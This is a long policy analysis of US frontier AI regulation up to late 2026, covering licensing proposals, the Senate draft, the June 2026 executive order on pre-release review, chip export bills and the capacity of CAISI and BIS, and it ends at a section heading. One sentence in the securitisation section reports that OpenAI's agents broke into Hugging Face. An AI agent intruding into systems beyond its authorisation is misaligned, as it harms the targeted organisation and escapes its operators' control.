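On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Microsoft endorsed licensing for the most capable models nine days later. Within two years Altman was arguing against government approval, and licensing looked politically infeasible. But in September 2026 the Republican leader of the Senate was negotiating over a power to block models.

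### How licensing came to look dead

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley led the subcommittee that heard Altman. Hawley was doubtful at the hearing because he thought agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they regulate, and he suggested letting people sue instead. That September the two senators still published a framework in which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. It included conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff to keep companies from gaining control of it. The senators did not turn the framework into a bill before that Congress ended.

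Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023), a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, had made a more detailed case in July in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once they deploy it, and that models spread quickly. If so, rules that apply only after release may come too late. The group recommended safety standards and registration, and considered licences as one way to enforce the standards.

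Critics objected to licensing for different reasons. In a June 2023 essay, "Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments could not enforce licences as training became cheaper. Their doubt about feasibility concerned implementation and had little to do with votes. In July Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, warned that licensing would end up "concentrating power in unsustainable ways", because only a few firms would have full access to the best models. In October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Meta had a stake because it released its own models openly.

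Senators looked for lighter rules. In November 2023 John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill under which companies would certify that their own highest-risk systems met government standards. Mitt Romney and three colleagues proposed licences for frontier models in April 2024 and followed with a bill that December, which expired about two weeks later when that Congress ended.

After the change of administration, licensing seemed out of reach. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". In May Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with a bill that would have required developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to Energy Department testing before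 deployment, but it did not become law. As late as 2 June 2026, President Trump's executive order on frontier models disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) considered this clause critical in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*.

Vance and Altman were saying that strict rules would do harm, and none of these statements is a forecast with a probability attached. While the White House and the industry's best-known executive agreed, it was reasonable to infer that Congress would not pass strict rules, but that inference depended on neither of them changing position.

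### Four powers that people call licensing

People disagree about whether licensing is feasible partly because they use the word for different powers. The table lists four powers that people describe as licensing or something close to it. The last column is an inference from who would bear the cost.

| Power | Who must prove what | Effect on timing | Likely opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before training | The developer, that a model which doesn't exist yet will be safe enough | Training waits while chips sit idle | Developers, chip makers, cloud companies |
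| Approval before release | The developer, that the finished model meets a standard | Every covered release waits | Developers, their investors, publishers of open models |
| Power to block after testing | The government, that this model is too dangerous | Release waits for the tests, and longer only if the government objects | Developers that fear a vague standard, publishers of open models |
| Emergency stop order | The government, that the danger is imminent | No wait before release, but a possible sudden interruption later | Businesses that rely on the model |

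The burden of proof alone can decide whether a developer may release a model. Suppose that after testing, there is still a 20% chance that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. If the developer has to show with 95% confidence that it could not, the regulator must refuse permission. If the government instead has to show that the danger is more likely than not, the developer may release the model.

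Approval and blocking powers also differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. A model that needs approval stays off the market until the regulator approves it, so an understaffed agency would stop releases without meaning to. Under a blocking power, the same agency would let everything through. A drafter can switch between the two with one sentence, such as one that treats an application as approved if the agency hasn't answered within 30 days.

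Approval before training is the hardest to defend politically, because nobody can test the model before it exists. It is also expensive. A developer that rents 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each pays $2.4 million a day, so leaving them idle during a 30-day wait would cost $72 million. Its advantage is that it covers models that a company uses internally but never releases.

A stop order is the least burdensome for developers, but it works only if somebody can still stop the model. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. No developer could do this for an open model after thousands of people had downloaded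 copies. A government that wants control over open models has to exercise it before release, so publishers of open models have more to fear from licensing than companies that run models on their own servers.

### What happened to the Senate draft

The Thune draft combined its blocking power, which companies could challenge in court, with a general duty. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), published by Reuters on 11 September, reported that companies would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The draft would have overridden state laws on some of the same risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

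Three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. This would have put some of the burden of proof back on developers, but only when the secretary asked, and nobody had yet said what "reasonable" meant.

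Expectations for the bill rose and fell within three weeks. Gold reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026), that senators might introduce it as early as the following week. By 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar had told Everett and Gold that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said any markup would have to happen in the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

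One obstacle was disagreement over who would run the tests, which Stan identified as the main fight. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. In October Cantwell published her own framework with six principles, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Time was also short, because the House planned to sit for only one week before the election.

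The president was a bigger obstacle. On 14 September Trump said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested to Rozen that he wouldn't sign a bill setting new rules. Even a deal between the negotiators would therefore have been unlikely to become law.

In early December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier bills, including a revised FRONTIER Act but not the Thune draft. None of the three would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable, but leaving those laws in place may lose the bills some of the Republican votes they still need in the Senate.

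### Approval without a law

While Congress was negotiating, the administration had already begun to control releases. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. By 5 May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) recounts that the White House abruptly postponed an executive order in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing, and issued a nearly identical one on 2 June.

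The order invited developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. Most of the bargaining seems to have been about how much time the government would get. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days, that some industry officials wanted 14, and that the signed version allowed up to 30. Participation was voluntary, but Levi and colleagues warned that companies that declined might find it harder to win government contracts.

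Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, its publicly available version. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that this effectively turned the voluntary scheme into licensing, because the controls forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from public access. The Brennan Center describes the action more narrowly, as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The two accounts are compatible if Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign.

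OpenAI's next release is better evidence of licensing, because OpenAI itself described the government's role. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI waited even though no statute required it to. The government finished its framework in August but did not publish it, so there are still no public criteria for these decisions.

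The voluntary arrangements grew again in December, when the White House announced that leading developers would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

### Who would capture whom?

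In 2023, critics of licensing warned of regulatory capture, in which big developers would help write the standards and then use them to keep competitors out. Economists have taken this risk seriously since at least 1971, when George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit and used occupational licences as an example. A regulator that hires from a handful of companies may also come to adopt their views.

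Thresholds that exempt start-ups partly answer the objection that licensing would favour the leading AI companies. Those companies' behaviour since 2023 is also hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the objection. If licensing benefited OpenAI, its chief executive would have had little reason to oppose pre-release approval in 2025, or its president to fund a network that campaigns against strict rules. But companies that fight a licensing law may still shape the standards once it passes, so conflict-of-interest rules like those in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework would be worth having.

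By 2026 the opposite danger had become more pressing. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions from it, including limits on what its models may say. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of politics, has a similar fear. It gives hypothetical examples in which an administration gives one party's national committee early access to a model and refuses the other, or holds back a company's model while letting a competitor release its own. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate decision to label the company a supply chain risk.

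This objection is strong against licensing through private conversations but weaker against a statute with published standards, deadlines and appeals. The Center for American Progress itself wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and judicial review. In 2023 the alternative to a licensing law was a market in which companies released what they liked, but after June 2026 it was partly an informal, unwritten form of licensing.

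### Cost and speed

A developer that spends billions of dollars on models can afford to have one tested, so delay matters more than the cost of testing. Suppose a developer is ready to release a better model every 120 days. A 90-day review takes up three quarters of that time, a 30-day review a quarter, and a 14-day review about 12%. If the developer works on the next model during the review, it still releases as many models per year, each delayed by the length of the review. Even so, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the June restrictions could hand Chinese developers a victory.

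Delay can harm safety too. The Brennan Center notes that Fable's ability to find security flaws could help banks and hospitals repair them, so withholding it from everyone would also deprive defenders of it. Supporters of licensing can reply that approval can come in stages. GPT-5.6 went to selected partners first, and only 12 days passed between that release and the reported approval of a broad launch. But OpenAI had shown the government its plans beforehand, so the whole review took longer than 12 days. A statutory process with hearings might be even slower.

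### Would the courts allow it?

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require permission before speaking. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal judges held that the government could not require a licence to export encryption source code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the decision is not binding, but other judges could reason the same way. A developer could argue that publishing a model's weights is also speech.

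The government would reply that it has long licensed drugs and aircraft, and that a model that can break into a hospital's computers does more than express ideas. It is uncertain which comparison judges would prefer. A licence based on whether a model could help build a weapon would be much easier to defend than one based on the political views in its output.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court let a state review films before their release only if the censor acted quickly, went to court itself and carried the burden of proof there. If judges applied the same rule to AI, a requirement for approval before release might be struck down, and a power to block releases would be safer. The Thune draft, as Reuters described it, met only part of this rule, because it seems to have left the company to bring the challenge. Congress could fix this by making the government ask a judge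 for the blocking order, with an exception of a few days for emergencies.

### How wrong was the old judgment?

Congress has not enacted a licensing law, and neither chamber has voted on one, so a prediction made in 2025 that none would be enacted by the end of 2026 would be right so far. The MONITOR Act, the closest bill to what Altman described in 2023, was introduced on 3 December by a Democrat, a member of the minority party.

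The broader claim, that no Republican leader would accept a federal power to stop a model, was wrong. Thune moved from supporting self-certification in 2023 to negotiating over a blocking power in 2026, and Cruz joined him. People who thought licensing was out of reach also looked mainly at Congress, but the administration found a way to hold back models without Congress.

The proposal had changed as well. Altman wanted a new agency whose permission developers would need in advance. The Thune draft gave an existing department the power to refuse, let companies go to court and offered them relief from state laws. Its progress is therefore evidence that a blocking power can be seriously negotiated, but much weaker evidence about approval before release and almost none about approval before training.

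The unwritten system may now make a licensing statute harder to enact while Trump is president. It gives his administration a say over model releases, with no published criteria, and a law with deadlines and judicial review would take away some of that discretion. But a developer that has had to wait for private approval might prefer a licensing law with written requirements, which would give the bill's sponsors an ally they didn't have in 2025.

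## Do appeals to national security and competition with China make AI rules easier to pass?

The Trump administration justified its control over model releases in the summer of 2026 on national security grounds, and it needed no vote in Congress. Supporters of other AI rules might want to describe their own proposals as protection against hackers or China, but this approach has worked best for limits on chip exports, which are meant to burden China. When a rule burdens American developers, opponents can answer that it would help China win.

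### What the framing offers a sponsor

Some of the advantages of appealing to national security have little to do with persuasion. A bill on chip exports goes to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, not to the committees where the FRONTIER Act stalled. Both parties have members who want to restrict China's access to American technology. In March 2026, House Foreign Affairs approved a version of the Chip Security Act 42 to 0, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

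A security measure also fits easily into the annual defence bill, and sometimes the president can act without Congress. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report on their largest training runs. The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. Rules made this way are quick to adopt but also easy to undo, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

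The framing can also lose votes. Suppose a testing bill has the support of all 56 members of the new Democratic caucus and needs four Republicans to end debate in the Senate. If its sponsors present it as a way to beat China, they might win five Republicans but lose two Democrats who dislike the idea of an arms race. They would then have 59 of the 60 votes they need.

### Nvidia's chips in 2025

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. In October 2025, the Senate voted 77 to 20 for a defence bill that included it. The vote was on the whole bill, so it is weak evidence of how many senators cared about chips. The House version had no such provision, and negotiators left it out of the final law.

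*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) recounts that Nvidia lobbied against Banks's bill with White House support. Banks later accused the company of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to fight it. The bill failed even though it had a security rationale, supporters in both parties and a place in must-pass legislation.

Meanwhile the administration was deciding which chips China could buy without a vote in Congress. In April 2025 it began requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell Chinese customers the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December, within days of the GAIN AI Act's defeat, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a 25% share.

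Officials defended selling American chips to China as a way to compete with it, because Chinese developers who rely on those chips have less reason to buy from Huawei. Opponents wanted to ban the sales, also to compete with China. So a legislator who agrees that America must stay ahead could still vote either way on a chip bill.

The H200 decision had less commercial effect than either side might have expected. The government granted licences in May 2026, but Roll Call reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter. By December Nvidia had stopped selling them. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) describes documents showing that the administration had approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies. Both accounts can be true, since a licence allows a sale but doesn't oblige anyone to buy.

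### The chip bills of 2026

In July 2026 US senators moved to add three export measures to the next defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called this a new escalation in the US-China technology rivalry.

The AI Overwatch Act, also from Banks, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in foreign data centres, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track where exported chips are. The MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking machines, including those of the Dutch company ASML, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls.

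Industry groups lobbied hard against them. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, led a letter to congressional leaders in September asking them to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. The letter made a security argument of its own, that tracking would undermine American diplomacy by persuading foreigners that they couldn't trust American products. In November Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to leave the chip industry alone in the name of protecting American technology. (The NDAA is the defence bill.)

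The Dutch government objected to the MATCH Act on ASML's behalf, and negotiators softened it. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the softened version would require the company to get American permission first.

A White House spokesman defended the administration's record, telling Roll Call in September that it had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". At that point, Republican leaders had accepted a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill that included the three measures. The House version did not include them, and the Senate had postponed its bill until after the election.

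By early December the leaders of both chambers had agreed to include all three. The last approval needed was from Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that he first signalled his support on 3 December. The sponsors had to win him over even with a place in the defence bill.

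Neither chamber had voted on the final text by 5 December, and Trump could still object. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that he might have to bargain.

Sponsors made much the same appeal to security in 2025 and 2026, so that appeal can't explain why the second attempt got further.

The scandal can't be the whole explanation either, because the 42–0 vote and the Senate agreement came months before it. Nvidia also had less to lose by then, since it had told investors to expect no revenue from China and export controls already covered its Blackwell chips. The AI Overwatch Act would mostly take away Trump's freedom to allow those sales later. Most likely the appeal to security won many supporters in both parties, and the events of the autumn made it harder for the remaining opponents to keep resisting.

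### "China would win"

Arguments for letting companies develop AI freely often rely on the same rivalry with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces this reasoning from Vice President Vance's Paris speech to OpenAI's and Google's submissions to the administration that year, which presented AI policy as part of a global contest. The paper argues that equating AI leadership with national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Decisions such as how much testing to require start to look like matters of national survival.

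Appeals to competition with China can fail. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws argued that a patchwork of rules would help China, but the Senate removed the moratorium anyway. The governors and child-safety groups who opposed it had concerns that the argument didn't address.

The competition argument weakened a security measure in 2026. In May, Trump postponed his order on early government access to frontier models, saying that the United States was leading in AI and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (quoted in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, binarybreakaway 2026). BGR reports that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns. The order Trump signed in June gave the government a third as much time as the postponed version.

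Even that version appeals to both national security and competition. Its opening section praises an industry that the government refuses to burden with regulation, then warns that advanced AI creates "new national security considerations". Officials worried about cyberattacks got a review process, but it was shortened and made voluntary to satisfy those worried about the race.

Opponents can use competition with China against safety rules more easily than against export controls, because safety rules slow down American companies directly. A developer that has to wait 90 days for approval can point to a Chinese competitor that doesn't. Rules that would also hurt China, such as a duty to protect a model's weights from foreign spies, should be the least vulnerable to this argument. Appeals to national security would do little to help pass a rule requiring audits for bias, and opponents might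 still object that it helps China.

### What the August framework requires

The June order gave several agencies until 1 August to design a process for reviewing frontier models, and White House officials confirmed on 3 August that the agencies had finished. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the tests and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not, although people sometimes describe it that way. The White House has chosen not to publish it.

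The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to choose the "covered" models by how good they are at cyberattack and cyberdefence. A model that was dangerous only because it could help design a pathogen would apparently not qualify. Participating developers work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who will get early access to the model.

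The government gets access up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to those partners, not before the public release. If the partners then have the model to themselves for 12 days, as they did with GPT-5.6, the public could get it 42 days after the government does.

The framework also exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to three people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This is odd on security grounds, since nobody can recall such a model after its release. The reason may be that open models were still less capable than the best closed ones. The exemption also fits the administration's wish to avoid rules so heavy that America loses the AI race to China. Even without the exemption, a voluntary American review would do little about the Chinese companies that make the leading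 open models.

The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the order is the first time the administration has directly addressed evaluating frontier models before release. Companies may have little choice about taking part in the review, even though it is called voluntary. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao 高, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai, quotes the Georgetown analyst Jessica Ji, who calls the arrangement a system of soft compliance. She thinks a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

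The secrecy of the White House framework for testing AI models has created new opponents. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its criteria and its restrictions on Anthropic, Gao reports. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, while open-source developers were largely left out. It also describes a coalition of groups from the left and right that want the text published. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

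The appeal to security let the White House withhold the standards that companies would need to plan and that Congress would need to judge whether the review works.

### Does the framing persuade the public?

Direct experimental tests are hard to find. A good one would randomly assign people to three groups and describe the same safety bill differently to each. The first group would read a plain description, the second would read that the bill protects against China, and the third would read that claim along with the industry's reply that the bill would slow American companies down. The third group matters most because voters in a real campaign hear both sides.

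*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to answering this question. People in seven countries chose between hypothetical regulations whose features varied at random, which shows how much each feature affects support. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing. This casts some doubt on the assumption that talk of security makes people want to win an AI race, though the experiment did not vary how the regulations were described.

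Polls show that Americans support chip controls, but not why. In the Reagan National Defense Survey, published on 3 December 2026, 64% thought policy on chip sales should prioritize keeping China from gaining a military advantage in AI, while 24% preferred to let American companies sell abroad. When respondents were asked simply whether the government should strictly limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, 57% agreed and 36% did not. Senator Banks used the higher figure when he told an audience that "over 60 per cent" opposed sending China the best chips, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

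Mentioning a military advantage may have raised support by a few points, but the two questions also offered different alternatives, so the seven-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the framing alone. A few more points of public support would probably not have saved the GAIN AI Act, which failed because of the White House and one company's lobbying.

### A prophecy that fulfils itself?

Scholars call this process securitisation. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) defines it as presenting AI as a security issue in a way that justifies exceptional political and regulatory treatment.

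In March 2025 Leicht argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that people in AI policy were treating the shift towards handling AI as a security matter as inevitable when it was a choice. Private investors were paying for AI development, the military was spending little on it, and Trump's allies in the technology industry wanted the government to keep out. Yet many influential people had reasons to predict that the security agencies would take over. Large developers could use close ties with the government to keep out newcomers, defence contractors wanted business, and safety advocates hoped to win over Republicans who would never regulate an ordinary commercial product.

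Other groups heard these predictions and rewrote their proposals in terms of security to avoid being left behind. Money and attention followed, and the predictions began to come true. Leicht thought the harm would be serious, because officials could dismiss outside experts for not having seen the secret evidence, and decisions about risk would move out of public view. He also thought the change would be very hard to reverse.

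The best reply is that AI systems became dangerous regardless of what anyone called them. Leicht came close to making this argument 17 months later in *Locked Down*, where he wrote that securitisation "will happen" because governments will not tolerate private control of systems that can attack critical infrastructure. By then Anthropic had built Mythos, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Leicht reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent got involved because small banks were worried about cyberattacks, a much more concrete motive than following a trend in Washington.

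The administration's behaviour supports this reply. It took office promising deregulation, and one of its best-known AI advisers fought the new order, so essays by safety advocates are unlikely to have persuaded it to review models. The new capabilities are a more likely cause, given the order's timing.

But the danger did not determine who would run the tests or whether the thresholds would be secret. The administration could have given the leading role to the Commerce Department's civilian testing centre and published most of the criteria, as it could for a review of biological risks. Leicht's earlier warning holds up well on these points. He now accepts that security agencies will be involved and wants to limit their control by keeping civilian agencies and outside evaluators involved too, and by having Congress pass the FRONTIER Act soon.

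Whether a sponsor should appeal to national security depends on the rule. The appeal suits an export ban or a power to block a dangerous model. It is riskier for a transparency bill, because officials who accept the argument may conclude that developers should send their safety reports only to the NSA.

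## Can the responsible agency carry out the rule?

Whichever agency Congress puts in charge of frontier models, its staff will have to read the reports, test the models and defend their decisions in court. Enactment is therefore only half of feasibility:

P(success) = P(enacted) × P(carried out | enacted)

Suppose a bill has a 40% chance of passing and, if it passes, its regulator has a 60% chance of carrying it out. The chance of both is 24%. Halving the regulator's budget might win the sponsors a few votes and raise the chance of passing to 50%, but if it also lowers the chance of carrying out the bill to 40%, the chance of both falls to 20%.

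### Seventy agreements

The classic study of this problem is *Implementation* (1973), by the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky. In 1966 a federal agency promised Oakland, California, about $23 million for public works meant to create about 3,000 jobs. Hardly anyone opposed the programme, and the money was available. Three years later the agency had spent about $3 million, mostly on a road overpass and architects' fees.

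Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 separate agreements that the programme needed from federal offices, the city, the port and others. If each had a 90% chance, and the chances were independent, the probability of getting all 70 would be

0.9⁷⁰ ≈ 0.0006

Most programmes do better than this, partly because officials can ask again. Someone who agrees 90% of the time will agree at least once in two independent attempts 99% of the time, which raises the chance of getting all 70 agreements to about 49% (0.99⁷⁰). Agency staff have to make these repeated requests, so a staff shortage does the most harm when a rule needs many agreements. An order to block a frontier model might need the developer to hand over the model, a laboratory to test it, an intelligence agency to share what it knows about weapons, and lawyers to approve the order's wording.

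The political scientist Terry Moe argued in "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989) that some agencies are weak because their opponents helped design them. A group that lacks the votes to defeat a bill can still bargain over the agency's powers and procedures. One of Moe's cases is the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The 1972 law that created it required the commission to invite outside groups to draft safety standards before it could write its own. This slowed the commission badly, and Congress later dropped the requirement.

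Supporters can also weaken an agency. They know their opponents may run it one day, so they write detailed procedures and deadlines to limit its discretion. An adviser should therefore read the clauses on an AI regulator's structure as closely as those on developers' duties.

### What to ask about an agency

- Legal authority: does a statute give the agency the power, or only an order that the next president can revoke?
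- Staff: how many people can do the technical work?
- Pay: can the agency compete with the companies it oversees?
- Access to models: can it demand a model before release, or must it ask?
- Budget: how much has the legislature provided, as opposed to what the agency requested?
- Deadlines: can it finish the detailed rules before companies must comply?
- Lawsuits: who can sue, and could a judge suspend the rule in the meantime?
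- Willingness: do the people in charge want the task?

The experts in the European policy Delphi ranked enforcement resources above any feature of the legal text. But two offices of the US Commerce Department show that money can't fix everything on the list.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates advanced models for the federal government. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the older name is still more familiar.

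CAISI has little legal authority of its own. A House committee advanced a bill in June to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out that many of CAISI's tasks come from the administration's AI Action Plan, which says only that agencies "should" do them. CAISI also needs developers' consent to access unreleased models.

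CAISI's budget is small for its work. Congress gave it $10 million for 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, and a loan from a technology fund raised the total to about $15 million. IFP estimates that a minimal version of CAISI would cost $26 million a year, and one able to do all its tasks would cost $84 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre that would cost $67–155 million a year to run. Representative Obernolte's bill would provide $20 million, though he thinks CAISI needs about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

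The table shows how many employees each of these sums would pay for at $350,000 a year per employee, IFP's figure for a technical specialist. It assumes that CAISI spends nothing on computing, so the real numbers would be lower.

| Annual funding | Amount | Most staff it could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for 2026 | $10 million | 28 |
| Obernolte's bill | $20 million | 57 |
| IFP's minimal version | $26 million | 74 |
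| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | 77 |
| IFP's full version | $84 million | 240 |
| Obernolte's own estimate | $100 million | 285 |

For comparison, the UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

Even with more money, CAISI would have trouble hiring. IFP's $350,000 figure includes a salary of about $195,000. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and he suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty". Representative Trahan's proposed Office of AI Security would have to recruit from the same small group.

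It is also unclear who runs CAISI. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The head of its parent institute has been acting director since. CAISI has also stopped publishing its evaluations. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings the industry dislikes, while others hope the move will bring more prominence and money. Either way, a bill that relies on the Commerce Department's testers should specify whom they answer to.

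### The Bureau of Industry and Security

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, would have to carry out the chip measures that congressional leaders agreed in December to put in the defence bill. Unlike CAISI, it has statutory authority, the power to punish violators and a long history of doing so.

BIS grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024 but had no long-term plan for how many people it needed, according to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. BIS has lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19%, according to a Bloomberg analysis reported by Tom's Hardware. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes a rule that added to the agency's work in November by requiring licences for five more countries and putting new restrictions on sales to foreign data centres.

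Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, says the agency has too few people. In July he told a House committee that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He wanted to expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669, and the number of officials posted overseas from 25 to 65. BIS asked for a total of $450 million for 2027, according to Torres (2026) in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*.

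An analyst shouldn't assume yet that BIS will receive that money. For 2026 the administration requested $303 million, as Axios (2025) reported, but Congress provided $235 million. BIS may not receive even the full amount Congress appropriates. In 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had given BIS, about a tenth of its budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

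The work of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has slowed in some areas. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that the average licence application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. She also wrote that, since October 2025, BIS had added no companies to the Entity List, its list of foreign companies subject to special restrictions. It had made 465 additions in 2023.

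Warren opposes the administration, but her figures on licences come largely from the bureau's own annual reports. The figures don't show that a lack of staff caused the decline. Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, attributes the slower licensing partly to turnover and a long government shutdown. But Kessler also insisted on personally examining nearly every application, according to Bloomberg's sources, and hiring more people would not fix that. The letter cites reports that the administration refused to list more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, former officials allege that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling.

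BIS has been much more active in punishing violators. Kessler testified that its penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, although a few large settlements can account for most of an increase like that. BIS seems able to enforce the rules its leaders care about. A bigger budget would not settle whether it would enforce a ban that Congress imposed on a reluctant president, because that is a matter of willingness.

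### California's offices and the EU AI Office

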